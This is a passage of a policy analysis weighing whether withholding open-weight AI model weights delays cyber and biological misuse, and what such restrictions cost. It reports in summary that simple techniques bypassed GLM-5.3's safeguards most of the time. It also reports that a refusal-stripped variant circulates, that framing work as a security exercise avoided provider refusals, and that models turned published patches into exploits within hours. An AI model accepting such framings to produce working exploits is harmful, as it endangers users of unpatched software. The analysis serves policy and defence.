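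Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time well. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found (quoted in Willison, 2026). CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, fixed far fewer. jixiaxue 知识库's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's May update, says that the model flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 65 and published advisories for them. At the average pace of those first six weeks or so, patching all 530 would have taken about a year. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because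 many of the reports were recent and a patch took only two weeks on average. But it shows that patching thousands of flaws can take much longer than six months, even if each patch takes only two weeks.

The head start lasted less than five months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

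It is unclear how much harm the head start prevented. Blanco relays Nathan Lambert's 6 October point that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, since attackers rarely reveal their tools and a month is a short time. By 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his position after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws. He thinks the strain on the people responding to them looks like "the system working". The disclosures don't show what open models contributed, because defenders' own searches also produce them.

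### From a published fix to a protected machine

A patch protects only those who install it. Most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test a patch before installing it to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. This used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. When they gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, it produced its first working exploit in under an hour and had eight within about 12 hours. Real attackers have also become fast. Digital Today reports that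 they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure.

Defenders usually need longer than a few months. Researchers who find a critical flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

| Step in the defence | Time it takes | Source |
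|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw found through Glasswing | 2 weeks on average | jixiaxue 知识库 |
| Fixing a privately reported flaw before it becomes public | Up to 90 days | The Decoder |
| Releasing a Firefox fix after it appears in the public code | 19 days (median for 18 patches in early 2026) | Xiao and colleagues |
| Offering a Windows update to 90% of the devices in a managed fleet | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 | Xiao and colleagues |
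| Fixing a flaw in a large company's systems | Many weeks or months | Xiao and colleagues |

All of these steps except perhaps the last fit within a six-month lag, so extra delay would add little for a single flaw in well-maintained software. It would benefit machines that take longer than six months to update. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, which may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for updates. Delay only postpones attacks on machines that nobody ever updates.

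The weights of a model that can build attacks from new patches are already public. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's code but not yet shipped. Its exploits let an attacker read files on a user's computer when the user visited a web page, and each took at most 48 hours to produce.

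Repeating the attack costs about $1,000 per release, but Ament and colleagues first spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment. The exploits for the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after they reported it. The fix should make further attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though a better model or better instructions might succeed.

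Even so, the result means that going weeks between releases is too slow. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an exploit built in two days can still leave users exposed for five. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster.

Restricting weights cannot shorten those five days. But an earlier restriction could have kept the exploits expensive for longer, giving software makers time to speed up their releases.

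Faster patching also leaves users exposed if they are slow to update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally protects these users by keeping detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. That precaution helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

### The hardware an attacker needs

The largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own, which might seem to give defenders more time. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory would take seven desktop computers with 256 gigabytes each. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn puts the price of such a machine at $9,500, so seven would cost about $67,000, and the model would run slowly on them.

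Most attackers wouldn't need to buy hardware, because hosting companies run open models for many customers and charge by the token. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 this way and didn't trigger a safeguard or refusal from any provider, including Z.ai. They had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe it the same way.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants no company to see what they are doing. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. This still seems to hold. Qwen 3.8 27B, from August 2026, fits on a good gaming card because it needs only about 14 gigabytes when each weight is compressed to four bits. Its Intelligence Index score was a few points above the converted score for GPT-5.2, which was about eight months older. This comparison relies mostly on public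 tests, which tend to overstate the abilities of open models.

For hacking, a more relevant example is GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. According to jyn, it runs on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware, and a version with its refusals removed is already online. When jyn wrote, nobody had measured how well it writes exploits, but jyn guessed it would be about as good as the full model or slightly worse.

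A home machine is also slow. One user got about 20 tokens a second from GLM-5.3-Flash on a $6,000 graphics card. At that speed, generating the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attack on its simulated network would take 58 days. A real attack would be quicker because many of those tokens are input, which models process much faster than they generate output. But a hosted model could do the same work in far less time.

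If large open models lag the frontier by six months and consumer-sized ones by eight to twelve, an attacker who insists on private hardware has to wait another two to six months. That is similar to the delay a joint restriction might cause for a well-funded team, but it applies only to attackers who can't or won't rent hardware.

### Biology takes longer

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that capable models could let attackers weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

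Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But making billions of doses and giving them to people took much longer, so "years" is a fair description of the whole job.

Defenders also can't use a preparation window to make a vaccine against a particular virus the way they can use it to patch software. Mythos Preview could identify an existing flaw in Firefox, but nobody can design a vaccine for a virus that an attacker hasn't chosen yet, so preparation has to work against many possible diseases. Toner suggests broad antiviral drugs, factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

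She doesn't say how long these would take, and says she isn't a biosecurity expert. Masks and DNA screening are probably the fastest, since they depend mainly on money and law. A government that had already decided to act might make real progress on them within a year, so several extra months could matter. New drugs and factories take longer. If such a defence takes three years and the lag is six months, a restriction that adds five months cuts the period of exposure from 30 months to 25.

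That calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, and part of the window has already passed. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping meaningfully. Governments therefore had the warning by then, and the delay from a new restriction would extend a period they could already have been using to prepare.

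### Does broad access help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions also slow down defenders. In the July 2026 industry letter quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), they say that open models let many researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei replies that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wants each model tested before release to settle the question.

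Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes an optimistic argument about the long run. It says attackers have had an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that defenders' tools had missed. If AI makes flaws easy to find, defenders can find them too, and that advantage shrinks. The argument is convincing for Firefox, which has a skilled security team and updates itself automatically. But Mozilla had Mythos Preview months before attackers had anything similar, so its success is evidence for giving access to defenders first rather than to everyone at once.

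Early access also leaves most defenders out. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, probably not including small companies that write software for clinics. An open model lets such companies check their own code without anyone's approval. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations could also use AI to patch the products they buy without waiting for the seller. That could eventually remove some of the delays shown in the table of patch times.

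For now, simultaneous access probably favours attackers, because defenders have to check flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and attackers don't. Those steps now take longer than finding the flaws, as Anthropic's May update points out. The problem is worse in biology because people can't install an update against a virus.

A developer of open models can still give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before its weights are published. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, Axios reported in August. But it planned to hold the weights back for two weeks, which is about the average time it takes to develop a patch for a Glasswing flaw. That leaves almost no time for anyone to install the patch.

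## Does the delay matter to competition between states and companies, and what does it cost?

A weight restriction does little to keep a country ahead of a rival that trains its own models, and the rival's supply of chips matters much more. The restriction also makes honest users wait along with criminals, and some honest users might have to pay three to ten times as much for a closed model of similar ability.

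### Criminals and rival states

Someone trying to protect hospitals from a small criminal group cares about when that group can get a capable model, while someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China cares about the best model the Chinese government can use, whether or not anyone else can download it. An American ban on publishing weights would not directly affect a model that Moonshot trains in Beijing.

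In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to this fear whether a model's weights are open. His secondary concern is misuse by criminals and terrorists.

His case for focusing on chips is that more powerful models need more computing power and China can make only a limited number of chips. He concludes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so he would stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.

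The catch-up formula roughly estimates how long a shortage of chips would delay a rival. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fixed budget would need a year to match today's frontier if methods improve tenfold a year, or about two years if they improve threefold.

The actual Chinese lag seems shorter than the formula predicts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei blames distillation for letting China partly evade the chip controls. But the formula also overestimated K2 Horizon's lag, so it may simply underestimate how quickly followers catch up.

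Chips also limit how much a country can do with a model it already has. At Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips per copy, running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 would take 64,000 chips. Each copy can serve many users at once, but an army or research programme using AI on a large scale would still need a lot of hardware. This is a good reason to think chip controls would matter even if China had every American company's weights. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support these controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors.

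### What free weights save a rival

Free weights can still save a rival government from paying for the training run, waiting for it to finish or repeating the failed experiments behind it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it, and a licence is hard to enforce against a foreign army.

How much a government saves depends on which models it could already use. China would gain little from the weights of Amazon's Ergo because China already has stronger models. A country without a strong AI company would gain much more from a free model, but it could use a free Chinese one.

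If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, Chinese developers would have a frontier model immediately and could spend their scarce chips on improving it. They could also train other models on its full token probabilities, which Anthropic doesn't sell. Keeping the weights private probably protects the American lead, but Anthropic already does that without a law. Better security against theft would therefore add more protection than a legal ban on publishing them.

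### Does a six-month lag matter more when progress is faster?

AI companies have started to improve their models faster, so each month of lag matters more. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

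Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its own index accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

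The doubling is not settled. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis of the 2024 speed-up, cautions that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

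If the doubling is real, the same lag in months now leaves a larger gap in ability. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post with redrawn versions of METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. A six-month lag would have meant a gap of about 7.5 points then and would mean 14.5 points now.

But the lag may not stay at six months, because followers can speed up too. The table shows what would happen if a leading company doubled its pace from 15 to 30 points a year when followers were 7.5 points behind.

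| When followers double their pace | Gap after one year | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| Six months later | 15 points | 6 months |
| Not within the year | 22.5 points | 9 months |

If everyone doubles their pace at the same time, the gap in points stays the same but the leader covers it in half the time, so the lag halves. The lag grows only if followers speed up more than six months after the leader.

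Followers will probably benefit from the acceleration too, but later. METR guesses that about 80% of it comes from AI helping with the research, and followers can also use AI, including open-weight models and the closed models that companies sell. However, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have stronger models internally than the public does and use them with vastly more computing power. Followers also lack the leaders' methods, and Anthropic made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

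The six-month row therefore seems the most plausible for now. It also fits the published lags on the Progress Index, which showed no clear trend up to November 2026. On that assumption, each month of delay that a restriction adds would hold back about twice as much ability as before, and defenders would have twice as much to prepare for in that month.

Much faster progress could make even a short lead decisive for a state. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A country six months behind could then face a rival with superintelligence while its own models were much weaker. This is a strong reason to care about state rivalry, but it only weakly supports restricting weights, since the rival would still be training its own models.

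### Why a six-week pause may delay abilities by only days

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that, in the group's forecasting model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the pause, so the training run can start later with better methods.

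Lifland's estimate of two or three days concerns a delay in when dangerous abilities first exist. Withholding weights normally doesn't change that date, but it delays when other people can freely use the abilities. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that withholding weights delays others by only days.

The estimate does show that the length of an interruption can be a poor guide to the delay it causes. The same group also modelled a waiting period, in which a company that develops a new model must wait before using it for AI research. Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A two-week wait could therefore cause more delay than a six-week pause, because it applies to every new model and each late start holds up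 work on the next one.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They say the delay isn't longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The delay from withholding weights is limited in the same way when people can download another model that is nearly as good. Both sets of estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

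A lead over a rival state improves safety only if the leader can use some of it to be careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risks, provided companies use the time for alignment research. However, he thinks American companies usually lead by only 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also supports coordination with China, but he wants to keep the export controls and considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

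### How long does a commercial lead last?

Companies that sell closed models could gain from a restriction on releasing weights because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company sees open source as part of widening access to AI.

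Sales data suggest that any one model's commercial lead is short even without a restriction. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between developers. They started counting in each model's fourth week to exclude the launch period. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20 weeks. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

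An open-weight model that matches a closed one after six months therefore arrives when many of these customers have already moved on. Delaying the open-weight model by another three to six months would protect only a small share of the closed model's sales. That share can still be worth a lot in a growing market. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before.

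Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers are unusual. Most are application developers who want to be able to switch models, and none are large companies with negotiated contracts. Those companies probably switch more slowly, which would make a lead last longer.

### What would honest users pay?

The best price figure comes from two 2025 studies, one by Demirer and colleagues and one by Nagle and Yue. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites them as finding that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally intelligent closed ones. At those rates, a business that spends $20,000 a year on an open model would spend about $67,000 to $200,000 on a closed equivalent.

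That is an upper estimate of what a restriction would cost the business. It assumes that benchmarks correctly identify "equally intelligent" models, though they often overstate how capable open models are. It also assumes that the price difference hasn't changed since 2025 and that the business has no other cheap option. But the business could keep using weights that are already public. Moonshot could also sell access to a new model without publishing the weights, though it would then face no competition from other companies hosting the same model.

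Zhang and colleagues estimate that prices for a given level of ability are also falling by about 70% a year, after adjusting for quality. At that rate, closed models would become as cheap as today's open equivalents in one to two years. A restriction might slow this decline. Prices fall because new models enter the market, not because companies cut the prices of old ones, and a restriction would keep some new models out or make them more expensive.

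Nobody has a good estimate of the cost to the whole economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight AI. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but the figure covers far more than AI models.

Björkegren studied how long-term US bond yields moved around the releases of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently. But attributing the changes to the releases assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields. Even then, a rise could reflect many things, such as companies borrowing to invest in AI or a greater chance of either very good or very bad outcomes, so a government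 can't use the result to estimate what a restriction would cost.

### Research that needs the weights

If companies stopped publishing weights, outside researchers could still use closed models to show that AI can do something at least once, or to generate solutions that people can check. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models aren't enough for studying the mechanisms inside a model, because researchers can see only the output.

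Withholding weights also makes ordinary testing harder. A company can change or withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which models had to say whether numbers were prime. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023, and both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable. Researchers also can't tell whether a closed model's behaviour comes from the model itself or from hidden instructions, filters and other software around it.

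Some studies need the training data as well. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes research that used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can exaggerate a model's progress. This matters for measuring the lag between open and closed models. Ai2 builds open models and wants governments to protect them, but the research is a concrete example of work that a closed model couldn't support.

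A restriction wouldn't end such research, because scientists would keep the weights they already have. But those models would become dated, and the most worrying behaviour might appear only in newer ones. Companies could instead give selected outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR. However, METR needed Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic controlled which non-public evidence METR could publish.

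Dependence on a few suppliers is also a risk for everyone else. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June would not have interrupted a business running open weights on its own machines. The market is already concentrated. In the median week, the ten bestselling models took 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. New models replace the leaders quickly, but under a restriction fewer companies could offer an alternative.

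### Testing instead of a general restriction

Testing each powerful model before release might prevent most of the harm while depriving users and researchers of only the models that fail. Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and he welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of access, in which a developer may publish weights only with credible evidence that it can control the risks.

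Tests don't have to take long. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot opened hosted access. Deciding what to do with such results is harder, because reasonable people could disagree about whether one complete attack in ten tries should block a release. Lifland thinks such contested decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he still wants governments to have the power to make them.

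Testing models every six months could miss a release completely, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and its stronger successor only 100 days apart. Axios reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Testers would also have to estimate how much more dangerous a model could become with further post-training, as GLM-5.2 did.

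Mandatory testing avoids more of the drawbacks of a general weight restriction when fewer models fail. If only a few models have dangerous abilities, most could still be released openly. But if every new frontier model is good enough at hacking to fail, testing would become a general weight restriction for the strongest models, with much the same drawbacks.
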